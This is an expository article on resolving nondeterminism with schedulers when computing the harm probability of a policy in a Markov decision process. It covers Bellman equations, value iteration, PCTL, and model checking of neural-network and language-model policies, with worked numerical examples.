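# Resolving nondeterminism when evaluating a policy's safety in a Markov decision process

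## Markov decision processes and why they need a scheduler

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves between states, partly by chance and partly by choice. The model gives a probability for each chance event, such as 0.1 for a wheel slipping or 0.01 for a message getting lost. For a choice, such as what a robot does at a junction, it lists the options and what would follow from each, but not how often the robot picks each one. Computer scientists call such an open choice nondeterminism. They use MDPs to analyse network protocols, to plan the movements of robots, and to study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from repeated interaction with its environment.

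Evaluating a policy's safety in an MDP usually means finding the probability that the system ever enters an unsafe state while an agent follows that policy, which is a rule for picking its actions. This probability is defined only once every open choice in the model is resolved. The policy resolves some of these choices. The rest may belong to the environment or to nobody in particular, and resolving them differently can give very different probabilities for the same policy in the same model.

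### Chance alone: Markov chains

A Markov chain is a model with no choices. It consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution does not depend on how the system reached the current state. A path is a sequence of states the system can run through, and its probability is the product of the transition probabilities along it.

*Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues) gives an example of a chain with three states, here called A, B and C. From A the system always moves to B. From B it returns to A with probability 0.7 and moves to C with probability 0.3. From C it returns to A or stays at C, each with probability 0.5. The path A, B, C, A then has probability 1 · 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.15. The probability of ever visiting C from A is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways to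 reach it for the first time, which is 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.3 + 0.7² · 0.3 + … = 1. If C were a bad state, the chain's harm probability from A would therefore be 1, where harm probability means the probability that a run ever reaches a bad state, with no deadline.

### Adding choices

An MDP has a finite set of states, at least one available action in each state, and a probability distribution over next states for each of those actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. Each step consists of a choice of action, to which the model assigns no probability, followed by a random draw of the next state from that action's distribution. A Markov chain is the special case with one action per state, as Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*.

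A choice left open in a model may be one that an agent or controller has to make. It may also represent the unknown behaviour of an environment or the order in which parallel components act. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2011) mentions a communication protocol designed for message delays between a minimum and a maximum. A designer who knows only those two limits has no basis for choosing a probability distribution over the delays.

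A small MDP in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows the difficulty this creates. A run starts in s0.

| State | Action | What chance does next |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | alpha | bad state with probability 0.1, otherwise s1 |
| s0 | beta | s1 for certain |
| s1 | gamma | bad state with probability 0.1, otherwise s2 |
| s1 | delta | s2 for certain |
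| s2 | (only one) | bad state with probability 0.1, otherwise a safe end |

Alpha and gamma are risky, beta and delta are careful, and no action avoids the last risk in s2. The example has three states, not counting the bad state and the safe end. It has no loops, so a run passes through each state at most once and everything about it can be worked out by hand.

### The missing factor

To find the harm probability from s0, one can try to proceed as with the chain, listing the paths to the bad state and multiplying the probabilities along each. The shortest path goes there directly from s0. Its probability is 0.1 if alpha comes first and 0 if beta does. The table does not give how often alpha comes first, so the product lacks a factor. More data about the wheels or the sensors would not supply it, because the factor would be missing even if every transition probability in the table were exactly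 right.

Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Total Expected Rewards in Markov Decision Processes as Least Fixed Points*, state that all the nondeterminism must be resolved before paths have unique probabilities. If we choose alpha in s0 but leave the choice in s1 open, the harm probability is 0.271 under gamma and 0.19 under delta, so it still has no single value.

A scheduler resolves the nondeterminism in a Markov decision process. It is a rule that takes the path so far and gives either the next action or a probability for each available action. Forejt and colleagues call it an "adversary", Heck and colleagues use "policy" throughout, and others write "strategy" or "policy". It is safer to keep "policy" for the scheduler that makes only the evaluated agent's choices, because a model can also contain choices that the agent does not control.

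With a scheduler σ in place, every path has a probability. Each step contributes two factors, one from the scheduler and one from the model:

Pr_σ(path) = product over all steps of σ(action, given the path so far) · P(state, action, next state)

Fixing a scheduler turns the MDP into a purely probabilistic model, the induced Markov chain. If the scheduler always takes the same action in the same state, we can build the chain by deleting the actions it never takes. A scheduler that chooses alpha in s0 and gamma in s1 induces a chain with a 0.1 risk of harm up to three times in a row, so the total probability of harm is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.81 · 0.1 = 0.271.

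The Markov chain is harder to construct when the scheduler's choices depend on the past. Forejt and colleagues describe a system that can attempt a task by a safe procedure, which succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise starts over, or by a risky one, which succeeds or fails with probability 0.5 each. Their scheduler uses the risky procedure with probability 0.4 on the first attempt and always uses the safe one after that. Because it can choose differently on different visits to the same state, the four states of the MDP cannot serve as the states of the chain. The general construction makes every finite path a separate state, which gives infinitely many. In this example, merging paths that agree on their last action, their last state and the scheduler's memory leaves nine states. Failure is possible only on the first attempt, so its probability is 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2.

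In the three-state example there are four ways to pick one action per state. A fifth scheduler tosses a fair coin at each choice:

| In s0 | In s1 | Harm probability from s0 |
|---|---|---|
| alpha | gamma | 0.271 |
| alpha | delta | 0.19 |
| beta | gamma | 0.19 |
| beta | delta | 0.1 |
| fair coin | fair coin | 0.18775 |

The last row takes two steps to calculate. With the coin, the value at s1 is 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145. The value at s0 is then 0.5 · (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.145) + 0.5 · 0.145 = 0.18775.

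The coin is an assumption added from outside the table, just as "always alpha" would be, so it isn't a neutral default. Its probabilities of one half also depend on how the modeller listed the actions. If s0 listed alpha twice under two names, the system would be the same, but an even draw among the three actions in s0 would raise the harm probability to 0.202.

### The lowest and the highest harm probability

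When there is no reason to prefer one scheduler over another, we can still report the range of harm probabilities. Heck and colleagues write V_min(s) for the lowest harm probability from state s over all schedulers, and V_max(s) for the highest. (Strictly, these are an infimum and a supremum, but in a finite MDP some scheduler attains each of them.) "All schedulers" includes those that use memory and those that choose actions at random. But Forejt and colleagues point out that schedulers with one fixed action per state already attain both values, so the first four rows of the table are enough to show that V_min(s0) = 0.1 and V_max(s0) = 0.271 in the three-state example.

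Trying out every such scheduler is hopeless in general. Two actions in each of 100 states already make 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The way round this is a set of equations named after Richard Bellman, which tie the value of each state to the values of its successors. A bad state has value 1, a state from which no run can reach a bad state has value 0, and for the others

V_max(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_max(s′)

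V_min(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. In words, the harm probability after an action is the average of the harm probabilities of the places it may lead to, and the extreme scheduler takes the action for which this average is highest or lowest.

The three-state example can be solved backwards from s2, where V_max and V_min are both 0.1. In s1, gamma gives 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 and delta gives 0.1, so V_max(s1) = 0.19 and V_min(s1) = 0.1. In s0, the highest value is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271, from alpha, and the lowest is 0.1, from beta, which leaves the value of s1 unchanged. The model's harm probability is therefore 0.1, 0.271 or 0.18775, depending on the scheduler.

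The choice of policy also affects probabilities in larger models. Volk and colleagues model a cooperative children's game, with about 22,500 states, in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The probability that the players pick all the cherries in time is 0.773 under the policy that is best for winning the whole game, and 0.912 under the policy that is best for picking the cherries.

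### Solving the equations

Working backwards fails when a model has loops, because the values then depend on one another circularly. The usual remedy is value iteration, which starts with 1 for the bad states and 0 for all others, puts these numbers into the right-hand sides of the Bellman equations, and repeats with the results. After n rounds, the numbers are the highest (or lowest) probabilities of reaching a bad state within n steps. For V_max in s0, s1 and s2, the first three rounds give (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.19, 0.19, 0.1) and (0.271, 0.19, 0.1), after which the values stay the same.

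If the model has loops, the estimates may keep rising forever, so the method needs a stopping rule. Forejt and colleagues run it on a variant of their task model in which the highest probability of success is exactly 0.75, and they stop when no value changes by more than 0.001 in a round. This happens after 23 rounds, with an estimate of 0.74849. The estimate is off by about 0.0015, which shows that the stopping threshold does not bound the error. The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early when computing V_max understates the danger.

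According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the standard method in popular model checkers (programs that compute such values automatically) had no sound stopping rule until about a decade earlier. Later variants also bound the answer from above. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) does this by also computing the probability that a run could still reach the target after k steps.

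Linear programming avoids the stopping problem. It turns each Bellman equation into inequalities, one per action, and looks for the smallest numbers that satisfy them all. For V_max in the three-state example the task is to minimise x0 + x1 + x2 subject to

x0 ≥ 0.1 + 0.9 · x1 and x0 ≥ x1

x1 ≥ 0.1 + 0.9 · x2 and x1 ≥ x2

x2 ≥ 0.1

and the solution is again (0.271, 0.19, 0.1). For V_min one maximises and turns the inequalities round. The answers are exact and the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but in practice the method often falls behind beyond a few thousand states. The test models of Forejt and colleagues have between 166,016 and about 1.9 million, and they leave linear programming out of the comparison for that reason. PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, run forms of value iteration by default.

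Loops can also give the equations wrong solutions. In an MDP from Parker, a run moves to a state with two actions. One action stalls by leading back to the same state or to the start, and the other tosses a fair coin. Take tails as the bad state. A scheduler that eventually tosses the coin has a harm probability of 0.5, while one that stalls for ever has 0, so V_max = 0.5 and V_min = 0. Heads has value 0 because a run cannot reach tails from there. If x is the value of the state with the choice, the equation for V_max becomes x = max(x, 0.5), which 0.7 satisfies as well as 0.5 does. The equation for V_min becomes x = min(x, 0.5), which allows anything from 0 to 0.5. The right values are the smallest solutions, as Batz and colleagues show in a more general setting, and value iteration finds them because it starts from zero and never overshoots. The linear program for V_min returns the largest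 solution instead, which here is 0.5. Forejt and colleagues prevent this by first setting the value to 0 in every state from which some scheduler is certain to avoid the bad state. In Parker's MDP that includes the state with the choice, which leaves the equations for V_min with a single solution.

Model checkers also have bugs, like any software. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the model checker output a certificate that anyone can check independently. An upper bound on V_max can be checked by substituting the claimed values into the right-hand sides of the equations once. If no value increases, all of them are valid upper bounds. This check requires neither solving the equations nor trusting the program that solved them. For example, if the claimed upper bounds on the probability of harm from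 s0, s1 and s2 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the right-hand sides come to 0.28, 0.19 and 0.1, then the bounds are valid because no result exceeds its claimed bound.

### Harm or safety

Some papers report the probability of harm and others the probability of staying safe. Every run either reaches a bad state or never does, so under any one scheduler the two add up to 1. Over all schedulers the extremes change places. Writing inf for the lowest and sup for the highest value, Forejt and colleagues derive it in one line:

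lowest safety = inf over σ of (1 − harm under σ) = 1 − sup over σ of (harm under σ) = 1 − V_max

In the three-state example, the safety probability from s0 ranges from 0.729 to 0.9 depending on the scheduler, and is 0.81225 with the fair coins. Papers can describe the same worst case as either the minimum probability of staying safe or the maximum probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Heck and colleagues use "safety threshold" to mean the maximum allowed probability of ending in a bad state, so a threshold of 0.1 requires a safety probability of at least 0.9. A reader who mistook the threshold for the minimum safety probability would accept a policy that ends in a bad state nine times out of ten.

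## What a fixed policy decides and what it leaves open

V_min and V_max range over all schedulers, as if a single party made every open choice in the model. In most models of an agent, several parties make these choices. A delivery robot's policy chooses the robot's turns, but not when a pedestrian steps out or which of two programs on the robot's computer runs first. So an evaluator has to separate the policy's choices from the rest, and then decide how to resolve the rest.

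### Where the open choices come from

The agent's own actions are the easiest nondeterminism to resolve. If the policy already exists, it resolves them without any assumptions. A designer can use the best case over the agent's actions to check whether any policy could be safe enough. The worst case makes sense when the policy is unknown or untrusted. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes models that embed a language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", which may return any of the possible answers. A guarantee proved this way still holds if the language model is replaced, but it can be far too pessimistic for any particular one.

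The worst case is the right assumption when the other party is an opponent who wants the harm to happen. Ordinary users don't want the harm, but without data on what they do, only the worst case gives a guarantee. Records of past users can justify assigning probabilities to users' choices as long as future users behave the same way, but they may not once they have adapted to the agent. The best case is defensible only if the other party shares the agent's goal and knows how to pursue it. Volk and colleagues model all the players in their orchard game as one player because the players cooperate.

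When components run in parallel, the order in which they take their steps is another choice to resolve. *Taming denumerable Markov decision processes with decisiveness* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) mentions the lack of any assumption about scheduling or relative speeds as a reason to use nondeterminism. The worst case over all orders then covers every machine the software might run on. It also covers absurd orders, such as one in which the program that controls the brakes never runs, so analysts often exclude schedulers that delay a component for ever. If the operating system selects the next program at random with known probabilities, that selection belongs in the model as a probabilistic step, and no scheduling choice remains open.

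Some details are open only because nobody has settled them yet, which Bertrand and colleagues describe as latitude for later implementation decisions. A team that will settle such a detail itself, after seeing the analysis, can use the best case, but a standards body that wants a guarantee about every conforming product needs the worst case. Assigning probabilities to the options is hard to defend because an engineer's future decision doesn't follow any known distribution.

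Finally, modellers create choices when they merge states to make a model smaller. Suppose a robot's policy leads to harm with probability 0.02 from one position and 0.3 from the position next to it. A model that merges the two no longer records which position the robot is in, so it offers both continuations as alternatives. The true harm probability lies in the range 0.02 to 0.3. The worst case is a sound upper bound, though it may overstate the risk if the robot never enters the second position. The best case alone can't support a safety claim, but the gap between the two shows how much precision was lost by merging. If the gap is too wide, the modeller can split the state again. Assigning a fixed probability to each position would need separate evidence, because the right probability depends on how the robot reached the merged state.

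### One number or a range

If the policy makes every choice in the model, fixing it leaves an induced Markov chain, and the harm probability is a single number. A policy may also choose at random. Writing π(a | s) for the probability that it takes action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over all actions a. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give an example with a position A from which an agent goes up with probability 0.3. Going up leads to position B with probability 0.2, so this action contributes 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B.

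If other parties make some of the choices, fixing the policy leaves a smaller MDP. The agent's unused actions are gone, but the other parties' choices remain, so the policy's harm probability is a range. Applying the Bellman equations to the smaller model gives both ends of this range. It always lies within the original range, from V_min to V_max, because every scheduler of the smaller model is also a scheduler of the larger one.

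In the three-state example, let the agent choose between alpha and beta in s0, and let the environment choose between gamma and delta in s1. The harm probabilities from s0 are then:

| Agent's action in s0 | Environment takes delta | Environment takes gamma |
|---|---|---|
| alpha | 0.19 | 0.271 |
| beta | 0.1 | 0.19 |

A policy's harm probability is between 0.19 and 0.271 if it takes alpha, and between 0.1 and 0.19 if it takes beta. The ranges meet at 0.19, but beta is safer whatever the environment does, because its harm probability is lower in each column. If there were good evidence that the environment takes gamma half the time, the ranges would shrink to single values, 0.2305 for alpha and 0.145 for beta.

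A model checker that receives the full MDP and computes V_min treats both choices as the agent's own. It returns 0.1, which is right only if the environment obligingly takes delta. Computing V_max treats both choices as hostile and gives 0.271, which includes an alpha that a careful agent would never take. To keep the parties apart, one can treat the model as a game in which the agent minimises the harm probability and the environment maximises it:

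value(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · value(s′), if the agent chooses in s

value(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · value(s′), if the environment chooses in s

In s1 the environment takes gamma, since 0.19 is more than 0.1. In s0 the agent takes beta, since its value of 0.19 is less than alpha's 0.271, so the game value is 0.19. Bertrand and colleagues describe an MDP as a game of this kind with a single player, and they note that Bellman equations also characterise the values when two players take turns. As before, when the model has loops, the right values are the smallest solution.

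The game value is the lowest harm probability that some policy can guarantee against every behaviour of the environment. It describes the policy under evaluation only if that policy is the best one. A policy that takes alpha has a worst case of 0.271, even though a better policy exists. An evaluator with a finished policy should therefore read that policy's row of the table. The game value is useful to designers who are still choosing a policy.

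### The probability operator in PCTL

Engineers usually write safety requirements for model checkers in a formal logic. A common one is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which the requirement "the harm probability is at most p" becomes

P≤p(◇ bad)

with ◇ standing for "eventually". In a Markov chain the formula compares one number with p. In an MDP it needs a convention about the open choices, and in the standard one, as Volk and colleagues explain, such a query ranges over all policies, meaning all schedulers. The formula holds only if no scheduler gives a harm probability above p. Since V_max is the highest of these probabilities,

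P≤p(◇ bad) holds in state s exactly when V_max(s) ≤ p.

A lower bound depends on the minimum probability instead of the maximum, so P≥p(◇ bad) holds in state s exactly when V_min(s) ≥ p. A nested P operator again ranges over all schedulers, independently of the scheduler considered for the outer operator.

This convention makes a negative answer easy to misread. Take p = 0.2 in the three-state example. P≤0.2(◇ bad) is false in s0 because alpha followed by gamma reaches bad with probability 0.271. P>0.2(◇ bad) is also false because beta followed by delta reaches bad with probability 0.1. In a Markov chain, one of the two would have to be true. In an MDP, "false" means only that some scheduler violates the bound, and it may do so through choices that the agent under evaluation never makes.

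The solution is to fix the policy first and then check the formula on the resulting model. With beta fixed in s0, the highest harm probability is 0.19, so P≤0.2(◇ bad) is true. With alpha fixed, the formula is still false. A designer who wants to know whether some policy can keep the harm probability at or below 0.2 should compare the game value with 0.2, because checking V_min ≤ 0.2 would treat the environment's choices as if the designer controlled them.

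A PCTL formula can require progress as well as safety. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) gives the example P≥0.99(¬collision U goal), where U stands for "until". The robot must reach its goal without colliding on the way, with probability at least 0.99. A robot that never leaves its parking space satisfies P≤0.01(◇ collision) but fails this requirement because it never reaches the goal.

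### Building only what a trained policy reaches

A trained neural network that maps states to actions is a scheduler, but it has no readable table of its choices. A model checker can still build the induced Markov chain by running the network. Starting with the initial state, it feeds the state to the network and adds to the chain only the states that the resulting action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more, then computes the harm probability on the finished chain.

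COOL-MC, a tool from 2022, works this way and uses Storm for the computation. It doesn't analyse the network's internals, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't limit it. It requires a model of the environment with finitely many states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state. According to Gross and Spieker, Bacci and Parker's 2020 method, MOSAIC, analyses the network symbolically and merges a continuous state space into a finite MDP. This handles infinitely many starting states, but the abstraction introduces nondeterministic choices, and the method scales poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

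A medical example shows what the chain adds to the range over all schedulers. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies a benchmark built from about 17,000 records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The benchmark's MDP has 717 states, nearly all of which represent clusters of similar patients. Its 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Over all policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. With death as the bad state, V_min is therefore 0.1249 and V_max is 0.367.

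The policy in the study was a network with four layers of 512 neurons. Its induced chain kept all 717 of the MDP's states but only 35,045 of its 112,821 transitions. The probability of survival on this chain was 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve within the model, so about one patient in eight dies under the network's treatment.

The perfect score is less surprising given how the network was trained. Gross first trained it to imitate an optimal policy computed by Storm. Then, during reinforcement learning, a shield (a component that blocks or replaces an agent's actions) replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The result confirms that the network learned what the training was meant to teach it, but is weak evidence about networks trained without such help. We also cannot tell from the exact survival probability how the network decides. In 93.4% of the states, the input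 that mattered most was the fluid dose of the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network has a simple habit of continuing or adjusting the last dose, which might fail outside the model. The model's transition probabilities were estimated from records from 2001 to 2012, and the benchmark's creators warn against using the model to guide medical practice.

Counting how often a network picks an optimal action is no substitute for analysing the chain, as Gross's work on weight-space programming shows. In this method, a large language model writes the weights of a small network directly. In one task, with 6,880 states, a taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had fewer than four units of fuel. In one run, a round of corrections raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting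 the requirement fell from 1 to 0. The share counts all states equally, but a single wrong action is enough to break the requirement if every path passes through that state. In a related task, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states and still completed both jobs with certainty, because their mistakes didn't affect the outcome from the starting state.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the same construction to five open language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The paper's tool turns each state into a text prompt, sends it to the language model, and reads an action from the reply. In Frozen Lake, a slippery 4 by 4 grid with holes in the ice, four of the models fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement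 learning. The fifth, a version of Mistral, had a probability of 0. However, its chain contained only four states, and any route from the start to the goal passes through at least seven squares, so this policy never reached the goal. An until formula requiring the policy to avoid the water until it reached the goal would have revealed this failure.

The chain also depends on how invalid outputs from a network or a language model are handled. If a network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC takes the first available one in alphabetical order. The tool for language models can use a default action when it can't parse the reply. In a taxi test, one model produced two faulty actions in a chain of six states, so the default may partly explain its reported probability of 0 for running out of fuel. The verified number applies to the deployed system only if that system uses the same fallback rule.

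### Top-ranked and sampled actions

Many trained networks output a probability for each action instead of a single action. The deployed agent may always take the most probable action, or it may sample one from these probabilities. Each method is a different scheduler and induces its own Markov chain.

Suppose an agent makes both choices in the three-state example, and its network gives the careful action a probability of 0.8 and the risky one 0.2 in both s0 and s1. If the agent always takes the top-ranked action, it chooses beta and then delta, and the probability of harm is 0.1. If it samples its actions instead, the two-step calculation used for the fair coins gives a harm probability of 0.118 at s1 and 0.13564 at s0.

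Loops can make the difference in risk between sampling actions and always taking the top-ranked one as large as possible. If the top-ranked action is safe at every step but sampling causes harm with probability 0.01 at each step, the probability of harm within 100 steps of sampling is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If the agent acts forever, the probability of harm is 1 with sampling and 0 with the top-ranked action.

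Gross and Spieker found such an extreme in a model of the climbing game Crazy Climber. The trained policy's collision probability was 0.0 when it always took its top-ranked action and 1.0 when it sampled its actions. The chain grew from 8,192 states to 40,960 with sampling, because it then included every state that any action with a positive probability can lead to. The choice made no difference to the reported results in two other games, where a chicken crossed a road safely with probability 0.7 and an agent dodging two obstacles collided within 100 steps with probability 0.84. COOL-MC originally checked only top-ranked actions, so we can infer little from such a result about an agent that samples.

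Language models normally sample their replies too. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt produced the same reply, because the software they used gave no access to the probabilities of the next token (a word or part of a word). Their results therefore hold for those seeds, and another seed may induce a different chain. With access to the probabilities, a checker can include the sampling in the chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) does this for models that generate sequences token by token. It unrolls generation into a Markov chain, cuts off branches using a probability threshold, and bounds the resulting error. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) likewise checks PCTL formulas on a bounded version of text generation.

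## What the scheduler may know, remember and randomise

The lowest and highest harm probabilities, V_min and V_max, depend on which schedulers we allow, and so far we have allowed all of them. Real pedestrians and opponents have fewer options, because they forget things and can't see the agent's internal state. Some restrictions leave V_min and V_max unchanged, but others can halve V_max or make it impossible to compute.

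Schedulers differ in three respects:

| | Narrower class | Wider class |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | deterministic: one definite action after each path | randomised: a probability for each action |
| Memory | memoryless: only the current state matters | history-dependent: the whole path may matter |
| Information | partly informed: some of the state stays hidden | fully informed: the choice may depend on everything in the state |

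Many history-dependent schedulers need only finite memory. Forejt and colleagues describe such a scheduler with a finite set of modes, a rule for changing the mode after each step, and a rule for picking an action based on the mode and the current state. Their scheduler that tries the risky procedure only on the first attempt needs two modes.

### Why one fixed action per state is enough

Memoryless deterministic schedulers, which fix one action per state, are enough to attain both V_min and V_max in a finite MDP. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (2013) cites this as a textbook lemma for unbounded reachability, which means reaching a target with no deadline. The same scheduler can serve every starting state, and *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (2012) uses one that attains the maximum from all of them.

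Randomising can't pass either extreme because it only averages. In an example from *Proving time bounds for randomized distributed algorithms*, one action reaches a certain state with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/3. A scheduler that takes the first action with probability q reaches the state with probability

q · 1/2 + (1 − q) · 1/3 = 1/3 + q/6

which lies between 1/3 and 1/2 for every q.

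If a scheduler randomises at many points, we can remove the random choices one at a time. If we pick one history after which it randomises and hold everything else fixed, the harm probability is a weighted average over the actions available there, so at least one action gives a harm probability as high as the mixture's. We replace the mixture with that action, then move to the next history. In *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, Giro and D'Argenio do this for all histories of up to N steps, of which there are finitely many, and the probability of harm within N steps never falls. As N grows, this probability approaches the total harm probability, so deterministic schedulers come as close as we like to the worst that randomised ones can do.

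Memory doesn't help because what can happen after a state depends only on the state and on later choices. If a scheduler does more harm after one route into a state than after another, it could use the more harmful continuation in both cases. We can therefore build a memoryless scheduler by choosing, in each state, an action that attains the minimum or maximum in the Bellman equation. Any such action works for V_min, but loops can produce misleading ties for V_max. In Parker's MDP, a run can stall or toss a coin. Stalling attains the maximum because it leads back to a state with value 0.5, but a scheduler that always stalls never reaches tails. To avoid this, Forejt and colleagues change a state's action during value iteration only when the new one is strictly better.

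The theorem also makes policy iteration possible. This algorithm starts with any memoryless deterministic scheduler, computes the values in its induced Markov chain, switches to better actions where there are any, and repeats. It must stop, because there are only finitely many such schedulers. Forejt and colleagues run it on a version of their task model in which the system may wait before starting and, after a failure, may stop or reset. This version has eight memoryless deterministic schedulers. The first one tried waits for ever and has a success probability of 0. The second starts at once and uses the risky procedure, which gives 0.5. The third uses the safe procedure and resets after any failure, which gives 1.

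### Where chance and memory matter

The theorem covers one harm at a time. Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, each certain to cause a different harm, and a regulator requires the probability of each harm to be at most one half.

| Scheduler | Probability of harm A | Probability of harm B |
|---|---|---|
| always action a | 1 | 0 |
| always action b | 0 | 1 |
| fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

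If the agent takes action a with probability q, the limits require q ≤ 0.5 and 1 − q ≤ 0.5, so only q = 0.5 meets both. Every deterministic scheduler breaks one of them. Each harm has a minimum probability of 0, but different schedulers attain the two minima, so computing them separately would wrongly suggest that the limits are easy to meet. Randomising doesn't reduce the probability of suffering A or B, which is 1 under all three schedulers.

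For problems of this kind, Forejt and colleagues solve a set of linear inequalities. Each unknown y(s, a) is the expected number of times a run takes action a in state s. Any solution gives a memoryless randomised scheduler, which takes a in s with probability y(s, a) divided by the sum of y(s, a′) over all actions a′ in s. In the example both unknowns are 0.5, which gives the fair coin.

The theorem also assumes that "bad" is a set of states. Suppose a toxic gas forms once a controller has opened both of two valves, and the model has one state, in which the controller repeatedly picks a valve. A memoryless deterministic scheduler always opens the same valve, so it never produces the gas. A scheduler with memory can open one valve and then the other, which produces the gas with probability 1. Checking only memoryless deterministic schedulers would therefore miss the danger.

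We can repair the model by recording in the state which valves have been opened. Forejt and colleagues automate this by combining the MDP with an automaton that tracks the relevant events. In their example, a device should give a warning before it shuts down, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. The combined model has separate shutdown states for runs with and without a warning, so "shutdown without warning" becomes an ordinary bad state, reached with probability 0.2. A memoryless scheduler of the combined model is a finite-memory scheduler of the original one, with the automaton's states as its modes.

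A small example in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez, 2013) shows that memory can also help when a requirement fixes the step at which something must happen. Piribauer and Baier (2024) mention in *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* that optimising the average cost of the runs that reach a target may even require infinite memory if costs can be positive or negative.

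### The coin and the hazard

An agent goes left or right according to a fair coin toss, and someone places a hazard on one of the two sides. The probability of harm depends on what that person knows about the toss.

| Where the hazard goes | Harm probability |
|---|---|
| left, without sight of the coin | 1/2 |
| right, without sight of the coin | 1/2 |
| a random side, without sight of the coin | 1/2 |
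| the agent's side, after seeing the coin | 1 |
| the other side, after seeing the coin | 0 |

If someone sees the coin and then puts the hazard on the agent's side with probability q, the harm probability is q, so it can take any value from 0 to 1. If the person instead relies on a sensor that shows the correct side with probability 0.9, the harm probability can only range from 0.1 to 0.9.

In an MDP where the coin lands before the scheduler places the hazard, "landed left" and "landed right" are different states, and the scheduler may choose a different action in each. V_max is then 1, and a deterministic scheduler can attain it without memory because the current state contains the result of the toss. If the model has the scheduler place the hazard before the toss, there is only one state in which to choose, and V_min and V_max are both 1/2. Delaying a random draw in the model is therefore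 a simple way to hide it from the scheduler, unless something else in the model has to depend on the result before the hazard is placed.

Researchers who study randomised algorithms distinguish adversaries in the same way. An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's code but none of its random draws, like the person who places the hazard without seeing the coin. An adaptive online adversary may use the draws made so far but must commit before the algorithm's next decision. An adaptive offline adversary knows every draw, including future ones, and randomising gives an algorithm no advantage against it.

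An ordinary MDP scheduler is closest to the adaptive online adversary, since it can use all past draws but no future ones. V_max is therefore not the worst case against every attacker. If the hazard is placed before the toss, V_max is 1/2, but an attacker who can predict the agent's random number generator can cause harm with probability 1. An evaluator worried about such an attacker should model the draw as happening before the attacker's choice. Likewise, sampling actions to be unpredictable protects the agent only if the other party must commit before learning which action was drawn.

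### Components that cannot observe one another

In a system with several components, a fully informed scheduler can base one component's choice on another's private data. Giro and D'Argenio illustrate this with a game in which one player tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses heads or tails. Over all schedulers, the highest probability of a correct guess is 1, because a scheduler can pick the guess that matches the hidden coin. The realistic maximum is 1/2, because the guesser cannot see the coin.

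Giro and D'Argenio trace the observation to Roberto Segala, whose 1995 thesis presented a theory of probabilistic automata, which are closely related to MDPs. In *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, Nancy Lynch (2025) recalls that the mixture of random and nondeterministic choices caused a key difficulty when she and Segala studied how to combine such automata. Their work led to task-structured probabilistic I/O automata, a model that restricts the scheduler.

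Distributed schedulers are another solution. In the model that Giro and D'Argenio use, each component controls some variables and can read some, possibly including variables that other components control. A local scheduler takes the history of the variables its component can read and gives probabilities for that component's own moves. A distributed scheduler combines one local scheduler per component by multiplying:

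σ(joint move, given the history) = product over components i of σ_i(move of i, given what i has read so far)

The guesser's local scheduler has no access to the coin's outcome, so under any distributed scheduler the guess is correct with probability at most 1/2. Luca de Alfaro's 1999 partial-information policies instead specify which states a scheduler can't distinguish. The scheduler must make the same choice after any two histories of equal length that look the same at every step.

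Under these restrictions, memory can change the maximum probability even for plain reachability. Suppose the person with the hazard sees how the coin landed, walks to where it is out of sight, and only then chooses a side. The maximum probability of harm is 1 if the person remembers how the coin landed and 1/2 otherwise. Giro and D'Argenio (2009), in *On the Expressive Power of Schedulers in Distributed Probabilistic Systems*, prove that distributed schedulers may need memory to attain the worst case but never need to randomise.

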